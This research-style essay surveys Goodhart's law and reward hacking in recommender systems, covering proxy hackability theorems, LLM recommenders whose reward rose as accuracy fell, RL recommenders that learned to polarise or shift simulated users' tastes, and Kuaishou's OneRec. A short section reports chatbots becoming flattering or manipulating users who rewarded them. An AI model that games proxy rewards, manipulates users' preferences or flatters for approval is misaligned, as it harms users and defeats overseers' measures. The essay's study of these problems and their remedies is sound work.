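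Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the target during optimisation. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resource this uses up. In the table, revenue starts with a sensitivity of 1/2 and diversity with 1/14, so pursuing revenue makes sense. At the second row, all four sensitivities are 1/10, and the operator should stop or change the target. They prove that if the optimiser wastes nothing and the operator revises the target often enough, targeting the currently most sensitive attributes steadily improves utility until the leading sensitivities become equal. Holding the omitted attributes fixed also prevents the harm.

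Both remedies require the operator to know roughly what is happening to diversity, which is hard to measure, and to well-being, which is even harder. But while a ranking target requires a number for every post, the operator can revise a target using only occasional measurements of the whole feed, which a quarterly user survey might provide.

#### Why a hackable proxy need not fail

Skalse and colleagues set a much stricter test in their study of reward hacking, where optimising an imperfect proxy reward gives poor results by the true reward. They call a proxy *unhackable* if no policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward, though ties on either are allowed.

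Suppose an app can fill its feed with friends' posts, how-to guides or taunts. Their true values are 3, 2 and 0, and their proxy scores are 1, 1 and 0. As long as the app must choose one kind of post, the proxy is unhackable. It gives friends' posts and guides the same score, but it never ranks a less valuable kind of post above a more valuable one.

The proxy becomes hackable if the app can mix these types of content. A feed of 80% friends' posts and 20% taunts has a true value of 2.4 and a proxy score of 0.8, while a feed of only guides has a true value of 2 and a proxy score of 1. Switching from the mixed feed to the guides therefore raises the proxy score but lowers the true value.

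Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every proxy reward can be hacked. If a system can choose from all randomised policies, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy in the same order as the true reward and those that give every policy the same score. This still holds if the system can choose only from policies that score close to the best on the proxy. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions.

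They also found that when the number of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor identical to the true order in how it ranks them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem, which fails if the policies all lie on a line when plotted by how often they take each action in each state. With only two feeds to choose between, for example, a proxy that doesn't tie them must either match the true order or reverse it. Even the corrected theorem doesn't show that engagement is one of the unhackable proxies.

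The first theorem proves that a gain on the proxy could come with a loss, not that every proxy must fail. In the example, an app that fully optimises the hackable proxy ends up with friends' posts, guides or a mixture of the two, worth between 2 and 3. An equal mixture of all three kinds of post is worth only 1.7, so an app that started there would gain by optimising the proxy. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict. The definition counts it against a proxy if the proxy underrates an excellent policy, even one that training would never find.

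*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the criterion clearly too restrictive and proposes a definition based on proxies that correlate with the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a narrower guarantee, that its repaired proxy is unhackable when the only policies compared are the one trained on it and a reference policy. This guarantee would be useful to a platform deciding whether to replace its current ranking.

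Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting which policies a system can adopt or limiting how hard it optimises. Experiments are needed to find out how often reward hacking occurs in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed proxies for nine reinforcement learning settings and saw reward hacking in five.

### Recommenders whose reward rose as accuracy fell

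Researchers have seen this pattern in recommenders built on language models. *MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source relative of OneRec, a system used by the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. The model predicts the next item from a customer's Amazon history. During reinforcement learning, it proposes sixteen items at a time, and training makes it more likely to propose those with above-average rewards. The standard reward is 1 for the item the customer chose next and 0 for any other, with an extra term that penalises the wrong items the model ranked as most likely.

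This reward doesn't measure whether a wrong item would have suited the customer. Kong and colleagues therefore tried replacing the extra term with scores from SASRec, an older recommender that learns from the histories of many customers. Accuracy fell markedly while the reward kept rising. They hypothesise that this was reward hacking, and show the result in a graph without giving exact numbers.

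*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, reports results for Amazon's industrial and scientific products. A model trained with the standard reward had the customer's next item in its top ten 17.1% of the time, compared with 8.9% for a model trained with the SASRec recommender's scores as the reward. SASRec alone reached 10.9%, so the model that had learned to raise SASRec's scores was less accurate than SASRec itself.

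In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) investigated which part of such a reward causes trouble. They split each SASRec score into the item's average score across customers and the remainder, which depends on the particular customer. They trained separate models on the whole score and on each part. The table shows how many different items each model ranked first for at least one customer, and how often the customer's next item was in the top ten. The figures are for the version in which the model names items by codes based on their descriptions.

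| Reward during RL | Beauty: items ranked first | Beauty: accuracy | Sports: items ranked first | Sports: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before RL) | 1,317 | 8.5% | 840 | 4.7% |
| Customer's actual choice, with penalties | 1,659 | 8.8% | 788 | 5.0% |
| SASRec score | 837 | 8.4% | 169 | 4.2% |
| Item's average score only | 32 | 3.2% | 15 | 3.1% |
| Score minus item's average | 1,830 | 8.1% | 699 | 4.3% |
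| Score minus average, rescaled | 1,915 | 8.2% | 1,652 | 4.6% |

Training on the whole score cut the number of different beauty products ranked first by more than a third, although accuracy barely changed. SASRec put 3,407 different beauty products first when it ranked them itself, so the narrowing came from training on its scores. A likely reason is that the new model could raise its reward by recommending products that scored highly for everybody, without learning much about the individual customer. Li and colleagues show that the average score contributes to the narrowing but don't measure how much.

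This is content drift, an unchosen change in the mix of content that results from optimising a metric. On beauty products, an engineer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed it. But for customers whose next item was of middling popularity, accuracy fell by between 9% and 56% across the two product categories and two ways of naming items.

Li and colleagues also tested a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour, a common way to limit optimisation. Making the penalty ten times stronger changed the number of first-place items by no more than about 23. Smaller training steps had a larger effect. In the version where each product had its own code, the model started with 857 first-place beauty products. Training on SASRec's scores reduced that to 544, but with steps a tenth of the size, the number fell only to 776.

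Subtracting the average worked better still on beauty products, but it may also penalise products that score well with everyone because they are good. In the table, accuracy on beauty products was slightly lower with the subtraction than without it. The reward based on customers' actual choices beat the raw SASRec score on accuracy and variety in both product categories.

These experiments used old Amazon records, so no live customers could react to the recommendations. They judged accuracy by what customers did next, which is only a proxy for what customers wanted. The failures occurred when the reward stopped tracking what customers did. Critics of feeds usually describe a failure one step later, where what people do doesn't reflect what they want.

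### What better data can repair

Some of the noise behind regressional Goodhart comes from a shortage of data. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), which studies training on people's preferences, proves that one lucky result for a poor and rarely tried option can mislead many algorithms. If a platform shows each of 10,000 new posts to two people, and each person has a 5% chance of clicking, both people will click on about 25 of the posts by luck. Showing those posts to more people solves the problem.

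With a billion more clicks, the platform would measure V + E more precisely, but it still could not separate V from the bait, E. It needs a different kind of data for that, such as survey answers. If such data halved the standard deviation of the bait, the winner among 1,000 posts would be worth 2.9 instead of 2.3.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to beat, using Bayes' rule, but Manheim and Garrabrant say it cannot be avoided. Both have a point. An operator who applies Bayes' rule will expect 2.3 from the winner, not 4.6, and will rank posts differently when some kinds carry more bait than others. If bait has a standard deviation of 2 for celebrity gossip and 0.5 for recipes, a gossip post that scores 4 has an expected value of 0.8, while a recipe that scores 3 has one of 2.4. But as long as the measure is inexact, some of the gap between 2.3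 and 3.2 will remain.

Data can reduce extremal Goodhart too, if it comes from the posts that the ranker now favours. A survey about ordinary posts provides little information about posts with three thousand comments. *Embedded Agency* calls this variant harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. An operator can still limit the damage by changing the ranker in small steps and surveying users again after each one.

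An operator needs experiments to detect causal Goodhart, because the error comes from mistaking a correlation in its records for a causal relationship. It could turn off autoplay for a random group of users and ask everyone a week later whether they had spent their time well. Platforms already run such tests constantly, so they are well equipped to find these errors, but they will miss them if they measure only minutes watched.

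Better data can't by itself stop adversarial Goodhart, because creators respond to whatever the platform measures, so the platform has to change what they gain from bait. In the creator's formula, bait has a weight of 1.5, so a platform that could detect and discount more than a third of its effect would give creators more reason to work on quality. Creators would then look for bait that the detector misses, and its training data would describe the bait they used before. The platform would have to keep updating the detector for as long as creators could gain by evading it.

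## How reinforcement learning can gain by changing the user

Goodhart's law applies when a ranker selects posts and creators using a flawed target, even if users' tastes stay fixed. With reinforcement learning, a system rewarded for later engagement can also increase its reward by making users easier to engage.

A recommender never observes users' tastes directly. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the photos. The system's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Users' tastes are therefore part of the situation the system acts on, even though its records don't include them, and today's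 recommendations may change them.

### A user worth converting

In an example with invented numbers, a user with broad tastes engages with ordinary items with probability 0.5 and with outrage items with probability 0.3. Each outrage item has a 0.2 chance of permanently changing the user into someone who engages with outrage items with probability 0.8. The system's reward is 1 for each engagement and 0 otherwise.

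Showing one outrage item costs 0.2 of an expected engagement today. In return, it brings a 0.2 chance of gaining an extra 0.3 on every later item, or 0.06 per item on average. With a discount factor of γ, all later items together count for γ/(1 − γ) times as much as one item now. Outrage therefore pays when

0.06 × γ/(1 − γ) > 0.2

which means when γ is above about 0.77. The expected totals, starting from a user with broad tastes, are

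always ordinary = 0.5/(1 − γ)

always outrage = [0.3 + 0.2γ × 0.8/(1 − γ)] / (1 − 0.8γ)

| Discount factor (γ) | Always ordinary | Always outrage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.99 | 50.0 | 77.6 |

The horizon can be short. If every item in a session counts equally, always recommending outrage earns more total reward than always recommending ordinary items once the session reaches seven items.

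The system can learn to persuade users without being programmed to. Its reward doesn't include users' tastes, and its engineers may never have thought about them. During training, the system tries different sequences of items, and those that start with outrage tend to get more clicks by the end.

The result depends on the converted user being easier to engage. If that user engaged with outrage only half the time, converting people would never be worthwhile for the algorithm. If people were harder to convert, the algorithm would only have to look further ahead. With a 2% chance of each outrage item changing the user, instead of 20%, showing outrage would be worthwhile at any γ above 0.97.

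*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result for a user who can change once and never change back. If some policy can get a higher average reward from the changed user than any policy could from the unchanged one, the best policy over a long enough horizon is to change the user. The proof does not establish whether recommenders in use optimise over a long enough horizon for this to apply.

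### What simulated recommenders learned

A gain that exists in theory may be too hard for a learning system to find. Several researchers have tested this on simulated users, and each had to decide how those users would change.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a system exploits such a gain. They compare the policy the system learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' tastes. Any difference counts as tampering, whether or not it harms the user. For example, a system that shows people the first episode of a serial to build an audience for the rest would qualify.

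In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a system makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the others. When partisans see an article from the other side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles rises by a random factor, to a maximum of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can make people more partisan, though they stress that they have greatly simplified it. The discount factor is 0.999, so the last click counts almost as much as the first.

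The system learned through Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. With left-wing users, the system began with mostly left-wing and centrist articles, and the clicks showed which side the user was on. It then switched to right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked, and showed left-wing ones for the second half of the session. With right-wing users, it did the same with the sides reversed. The system had no way to polarise centrists in the simulation, and it showed them centrist articles. It followed the same pattern with partisans it had not trained on.

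By a rough estimate, a strong-left user would click on about 12 of 30 left-wing articles if nothing changed. If eight right-wing articles were enough to push that user to the maximum, the session would produce about 17 clicks instead.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that picks sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then sticks with the one that got the best response. It got about as much reward as the trained system. They find this worrying because training repeatedly led to tampering even though a similarly rewarding alternative existed. The result could partly reassure an operator, since banning deliberate tampering might reduce engagement only slightly. But the crude rule would show each partisan about three articles from the other side during its random phase, so some of its clicks also came from polarised users.

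In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) assumed that users move towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, while still giving weight to what they like now. In their simulation, tastes are positions on a circle, and everyone starts near 130 degrees. The researchers made users more predictable around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from users with tastes near those points.

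The RL system drove users' tastes to a single point, and a myopic system did the same to a lesser degree. Carroll and colleagues call this an *induced preference shift*, a change in taste caused by the recommendations. They scored each system's choices by users' tastes at the time, their starting tastes, and the tastes users would have developed with a random feed. The table includes versions trained with a penalty for shifting tastes.

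| System | Score by tastes at the time | Score by starting tastes | Score by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| RL, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column shows engagement, where RL beat the myopic system by 31%. Judged by the users' starting tastes, RL's choices had a slightly negative value. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that an RL system would act on its incentive to shift tastes, and that real settings may differ. The experiment shows that training can find such an incentive, but it doesn't measure how often one exists.

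#### When an outer loop selects the models

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a myopic system, which gets no reward for later engagement, may not be safe from this incentive. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that a system causes in the data it will later receive. A news app could do this by changing its readers' interests, or by driving away everyone except football fans, whose clicks are easy to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause such a shift *hidden* if a system could gain from the shift but its training doesn't lead it to cause one.

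In one small test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. A learner trained only on the present reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had cooperated one step earlier had an extra point when the program compared them, so it tended to copy them. Cooperation spread even though the reward inside each learner's own training still favoured defecting. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made cooperation more likely to spread.

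Myopic Q-learning sometimes failed the test even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. A learner that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so its estimated value for the present choice includes a reward that the previous choice produced.

Companies also create an outer loop when they test several rankers and keep the one with the best results. Two myopic rankers, for example, might compete for the user with broad tastes. One shows only ordinary items. The other shows outrage at random a fifth of the time until the user has changed, then shows only outrage. The ordinary ranker wins a five-item test by 2.5 engagements to 2.4, but loses a 100-item test by 50 to about 72. The longer test therefore selects the ranker that changes the user, even though neither was trained to optimise anything beyond the next click.

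Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that showing people a topic always increases their interest in it, and that people who like what they see come back more often. Adding the outer loop made the recommender more accurate and made users' interests shift faster and further. The outer loop increased the shift only once accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that less accurate systems couldn't exploit the incentive. The assumptions make some shift inevitable, so the result shows only that the outer loop can make it larger.

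#### Evidence from chatbots

Chatbots offer some evidence from real use. Companies train many of them on people's ratings of their answers, which Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue can reward flattery, an air of authority or the hiding of information. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) found that chatbots trained on feedback from simulated users could learn to manipulate the few who rewarded it while behaving normally with the rest. The OpenAI case involved real users, but a flattering answer can earn a thumbs-up at once,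 so the case shows what can go wrong when the target is immediate approval, not that a system changed people's tastes for a later reward.

### Taking away the incentive

Myopic training reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a myopic system shows outrage to users with broad tastes one time in twenty, to check whether anyone likes it. After 100 items, it will have converted about 63% of these users, and their clicks will then bring them more outrage. An RL system that always chose outrage would pass 63% after five items, so myopia makes conversion twenty times slower in this example.

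Krueger and colleagues tried to deal with the outer loop by *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner gets that copy next, so it no longer looks better than its rivals. This worked in their small tests, except that some cooperation still occurred in small populations with very frequent comparisons. It did not work in the news simulation.

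A short horizon can also hide harm. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks at first but later makes people trust the recommendations less. Only a system with a longer horizon can learn to avoid clickbait, which they report was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Facebook's long test of notifications showed the same conflict between early and later engagement. An operator that shortens the horizon to prevent tampering may therefore get more clickbait.

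As a compromise, Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest that a feed could combine a myopic model for the user's engagement with RL models for the interests of other groups, such as creators or society at large. But creators earn more when users become keener on what they make, so an RL model optimised for creators' interests could also have an incentive to change users.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method that keeps the long horizon but leaves out any reward that comes from changing the user. In its example, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short one. An agent trained with ordinary RL learns to push the person into the river. The path-specific agent is trained on the reward it would get if the person stayed put, so it takes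 the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short one.

For a recommender, the user's tastes take the place of the person on the path. Engineers calculate future engagement as though those tastes followed a default course, such as staying as they are now. An outrage item then scores 0.3 and an ordinary one 0.5, however many future steps the calculation covers. If something other than the recommender, such as an election, makes the user keener on outrage, the system will still show more of it.

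This removes the incentive to change tastes, but tastes may still change as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a version of Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Interests drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. They still drifted, as they did even when a program picked articles at random, because the simulated users are built to grow keener on whatever they see.

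The method is therefore safe only if tastes are *stable*, which Farquhar and colleagues define as unlikely to change for the worse unless something is deliberately pushing them. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people hear arguments from many directions. But they also describe a user for whom the most interesting content is radicalising. A system could radicalise that user just by accurately predicting their next click.

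The training target is also hard to calculate in practice, because a company has to know how people would have responded if their tastes had developed differently. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't reveal this for effects that unfold over more than one step. The company would have to simulate its users, and the result would be only as good as its assumptions about how they change.

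### Limiting the change itself

Carroll and colleagues (2022) directly penalise a recommender for moving users away from changes of taste they define as safe, which creates a trust region around those changes. In their simulation, they treat it as safe for users to keep their starting tastes or to develop the tastes a random feed would produce. The random feed stands in for how tastes would naturally develop without a recommender.

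The penalty raised the RL system's score, judged by users' starting tastes, from −0.08 to 6.21. It also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers describe this loss as slight, but it was 30% and left engagement below that of the plain myopic system. A company might give up RL altogether rather than accept that.

Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of past behaviour to forecast how a recommender would change users' tastes before anyone had used it, which an operator would value. A penalised system trained on this model did almost as well as one trained directly on the simulated users. The forecasts made unpenalised RL look less harmful than it was, but they ranked the systems correctly. The model needs an assumption about how people with given tastes choose between items, which would be hard to get right for real users.

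Deciding which changes are safe is more troublesome. Penalising any departure from a user's starting tastes treats every new interest as damage. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a related problem with recommenders that rely on an old model of the user, which would still show very little politics to someone who had become interested in it on their own. The random feed allows for some change, but it isn't neutral. In the simulation, it moved tastes in the opposite direction from the other systems. If half the uploads to a video app were gambling clips, half of a random feed would be too.

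Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, ask how a system could keep tastes nearly still. They assume that people grow fonder of what they already like and more averse to what they already dislike. A user's tastes and each item are arrows of length 1, and affinity ranges from −1 to 1 depending on how closely the arrows line up. After each item, the user's arrow moves by

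change in tastes = η × affinity × item

where η sets how impressionable the user is, and is then scaled back to length 1.

In this model, a system could easily get high ratings by repeatedly showing a user almost anything they mildly like. With η at 0.1, an affinity of 0.2 for an item rises to 0.47 after ten showings, 0.81 after twenty and 0.96 after thirty. High engagement would then be no evidence that the system had matched the user's original tastes.

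Dean and Morgenstern show that a system can instead choose a mix of items whose effects roughly cancel out, if the available content is varied enough. For a user who likes history and science equally, a history video shifts their tastes towards history and a science video shifts them back. Dean and Morgenstern also give conditions under which the system can work out the user's initial tastes from the user's reactions.

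Much here depends on the assumption about users. Someone who gets bored with history after ten videos changes in the opposite direction from the model's prediction. A system that succeeded in preserving users' tastes would also stop those tastes from changing through curiosity. Krueger and colleagues object to this aim, since people also change their minds because of good arguments or evidence. The tastes it preserved might themselves be the result of earlier recommendations.

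Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that all these methods leave out what users think of the change. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gave him a taste for mushrooms would help him, but a penalty on shifts would discourage it from doing so.

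Ashton and Franklin propose that a system should tell people how a recommendation is likely to change them and ask whether they mind, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about their tastes, so that someone with an unexplained run of 1970s musicals in their history could dismiss it as an anomaly. To give such warnings, the system would need to forecast each item's effect, which is the hard part of Carroll and colleagues' method. People's answers would also depend on how the system asked.

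Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could also change users' meta-preferences. A user who has come to prefer outrage may then sincerely report being glad of the change. Ashton and Franklin consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences, but don't know how hard they would be to shift.

### Which version of the user should judge

Each of these remedies needs a baseline for how the user's tastes could legitimately have developed. The path-specific method needs a default, the trust region needs a set of safe shifts, and stationarity uses the user's current tastes. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight possible objectives, assuming that the designer knows exactly how a person would evaluate everything before and after each change. Even with that knowledge, every objective either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be useful.

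The example of the user with broad tastes can illustrate five of them. In the table, the engagement probabilities are used as the value each version of the user places on an item. The figures are also based on the assumptions that the converted user values ordinary items at 0.2 and that the present feed is half ordinary items and half outrage.

| Whose tastes count | What the objective favours | Drawback |
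|---|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Always outrage over always ordinary, from seven items | Rewards converting the user |
| The user's at the end | Always outrage over always ordinary, from three items | Conversion also raises the value of everything shown earlier |
| The user's at the start | Ordinary items | A user who arrives already converted gets only outrage |
| Those the user would have had without the system | Ordinary items, if tastes would have stayed broad | Gives no credit for improving on the natural course |
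| Those of both versions, each at least as well off as now | The present feed | Blocks every change |

The present feed is worth 0.40 per item to the user with broad tastes and 0.50 to the converted one. The last row follows because more outrage would make the first worse off and less would make the second worse off. Carroll and colleagues propose this objective because it can't harm any version of the user relative to the baseline, but in several of their examples it permits only doing nothing. What it permits also depends on what counts as doing nothing. If the alternative were no feed, worth 0 to everyone, both versions of the user would accept any feed.

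Judging results by a user's starting tastes can make the user miserable, even though it seems the most respectful choice. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant designed to serve his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

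They also point out that the mathematics may not determine which changes are acceptable. If birdwatching replaced outrage in the worked example, every number would stay the same. A system with a long horizon would keep showing birdwatching videos to people who mostly ignored them, until some became enthusiasts. Many would call that a good recommendation, but their reason would have to come from their opinions of birdwatching and outrage.

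This is a serious obstacle to designing a recommender that is right about every change of taste, but steering requires much less. Carroll and colleagues note that people usually help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count when tastes change. An operator could name one shift it wants to prevent, such as people who arrived with broad interests ending up with feeds full of outrage. It could then compare users of the RL system with a group that had a myopic feed for the same few months. The comparison would show whether the longer horizon was producing the shift, though it wouldn't reveal anyone's natural tastes. The operator would still have to decide which shifts to prevent, such as one towards outrage but not one towards birdwatching, because engagement data can't settle that question.

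## What reinforcement learning does in the recommenders now in use

Training rewards a recommender for changing its users only if their later behaviour counts towards the reward. The label "reinforcement learning" (RL) doesn't show whether that behaviour counts. Kuaishou uses RL in a system that optimises only for the next video. Pinterest avoided RL algorithms but built a system that credits each recommendation with what the user does for the rest of the session.

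Large platforms began publishing RL systems in the late 2010s. In 2018, Gauci and colleagues described Horizon, Facebook's open-source RL platform, which the company used for decisions such as whether to send a notification. In 2019, Chen and colleagues at Google described a YouTube recommender trained with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The system learned from records of what an older recommender had shown, so it had to correct for differences between the old policy and the new one. If the new policy would show a video twice as often as the old one did, each record of that video counts double. An exact correction would also multiply in the corresponding ratio for every later step, but such products vary wildly. According to *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy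 Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026), Chen and colleagues' version kept a single ratio.

SlateQ, also from 2019, handles feeds that show several items at once. There are too many possible lists for a system to learn the value of each, so SlateQ calculates the value of a list from the values of its items.

### OneRec and the reward for a single video

Kuaishou has published unusually full details of its recommender. The OneRec team's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that generates recommendations directly instead of retrieving candidate videos and then ranking them. The model generates a three-part code for each video it recommends, from coarse to fine, much as a language model generates words. At the time of the report, the model handled about a quarter of requests on Kuaishou's two main feeds, which had 400 million daily users.

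Engineers first train the model to predict which videos people were shown in the past. The old recommender chose those videos, so the team uses RL to get beyond what it could do:

1. The training program samples 1% of the users in the incoming data.
2. The current model generates 512 videos for each of them.
3. A reward model predicts how the user would respond to each video and gives it a score.
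4. The program compares each score with the rest of the group.
5. Training makes the videos with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

The comparison uses the formula

advantage = (video's score − group average) / group standard deviation

In a group of four videos with scores of 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04, the advantages are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Nobody has to watch the videos for this training, because all the scores are predictions.

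Kuaishou calls the score the P-Score, short for preference score. It comes from a neural network with a separate branch for each kind of response, such as clicks, long views and likes, and a final part that combines them. The team presents it as more personal than a weighted sum of predictions. But people still set weights, which determine how much each response counts when the network learns. A network that fitted this training target perfectly would output

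P-Score = Σ (weight × probability of the action) / Σ weights

Suppose a view has a weight of 1, a like 3 and a comment 6. A video with probabilities of 0.6, 0.05 and 0.01 for these actions would have a weighted sum of 0.81, which is divided by 10 to give a score of 0.081. Apart from the division, the calculation is the same as in the value model. A real network won't fit perfectly, and it may rank videos better than separate predictions would, but it is trained on the same kind of target.

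This calculation does not depend on what the user does after the video. Each recommendation is a complete episode, as if the discount factor were zero, so the best policy is to show the video with the highest P-Score. An ordinary ranker using the same scores would show the same video. Matveev and colleagues therefore argue that OneRec learns to agree with its reward model and does not optimise long-term reward.

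RL is still useful to Kuaishou because no ranker can score billions of videos for every request. RL trains the generator to propose high-scoring videos, which matters most when it proposes few. In live tests that used predicted viewing as the reward, RL increased time in the app by 0.49% when the generator proposed 32 videos, but by only 0.09% when it proposed 512.

In the final comparison with Kuaishou's old system, most of the gain also depended on one-step scoring. In a week-long test on the main feed, the generator alone, trained with RL, increased time in the app by only 0.01%. When the reward model also chose among the generated videos before the user saw them, the increase was 0.54%.

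OneRec's training therefore lacks the incentive to tamper that a long horizon can create, although it can still change tastes as a side effect.

A reward can also go wrong over a single step. When the team generated training videos with the latest version of the model instead of a fixed earlier one, predicted viewing rose by 5.6% but time in the app by only 0.04%. The *OneRec Technical Report* attributes this to a poorly defined reward and "slight reward hacking". After RL, more than half of the codes the model generated also no longer matched any video, because the preference reward did nothing to keep them valid. The engineers added a reward for valid codes, which raised the valid share to 95%. They can add rewards for the platform's wider goals in the same way.

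### Replacing predictions with real viewing

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) warns that a recommender can learn to exploit biases in the reward model without improving its recommendations. The deployed version of OneRec-V2 therefore learns from people's real responses to videos they were shown.

The new reward is based on how long someone watched a video compared with how long they usually watch videos of similar length, so long videos do not score well merely because they are long. If a user watches 40 seconds of a one-minute video, and watched 40 seconds or less of nine in ten comparable videos, the video scores 0.9. Videos with scores in the top quarter of a training batch get a reward of +1, those that users explicitly disliked get −1, and the rest get 0.

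Real feedback removes one source of error, since the system no longer earns rewards for mistaken predictions about videos nobody has watched. The team says that real feedback avoids reward hacking, but watch time is still a proxy. The street-fight clips that the man watched until midnight would still score highly unless he pressed "dislike", whatever he thought of them the next morning.

The team compared the two kinds of reward, and a hybrid of them, in live tests on the main Kuaishou feed. All three versions also had a new architecture, so the gains over the first OneRec are not due to RL alone.

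| Change from the first OneRec | Reward model | Real feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Follows | +7.3% | +2.0% | +8.5% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |

The differences in time in the app are smaller than the 0.1% that Kuaishou treats as statistically significant, but comments rose by 15.5% with one reward and 0.9% with the other. A platform worried about arguments could evidently have far fewer comments while barely reducing time in the app, although the team doesn't report what the comments were like.

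OneRec-V2 also learns from responses to its own recommendations. When the team trained it only on responses to the older system's choices, comments on the main feed fell by 5.0%. When the training data also included responses to its own recommendations, comments rose by 6.4%. The team describes this as self-improvement. It is also a feedback loop, because the videos the system shows determine much of what it learns about users next.

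In the standard test, OneRec-V2 handled only a quarter of the experimental group's requests. When it handled every request from a separate group, engagement rose, but views of cold-start videos (new ones with little viewing history) fell by 44.7% on the main feed and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. This is large-scale content drift, and the team calls it a critical challenge. The test doesn't show whether RL, the architecture or their combination caused the drop. The results suggest that a partial rollout can be a poor guide to how a feed will change once a system handles every request.

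The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* acknowledges that the system links short-term rewards to long-term ones with rules and does not optimise long-term value directly. The team intends to change this, so a later version could have the incentive that OneRec now lacks.

### Rewards that reach further

Engineers at Pinterest have tested a system that optimises over a session (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *RecoMind*). Its reward is the predicted probability that a user will save a video. It trains on a simulator built from the company's existing prediction model, because random experiments would annoy real users. After each video, the simulator adds the predicted response to the user's history, which affects the next prediction.

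The discount factor is 0.75, so a video five steps ahead counts for 24% as much as the present one, and a video ten steps ahead for 6%. In the earlier invented example, converting a user to outrage increased the total discounted reward only if the discount factor was above about 0.77. A factor of 0.75 is just too low, but it would be high enough if users were slightly easier to convert.

This system's training does account for the user's later state, but only as the simulator represents it. A video can earn credit by making the user's history look like that of someone who saves many videos. The prediction model learned these patterns from past sessions. If people who watched a craft video went on to save more crafts, they may already have liked crafts. The system could therefore learn to exploit changes in users that occur only in the simulator.

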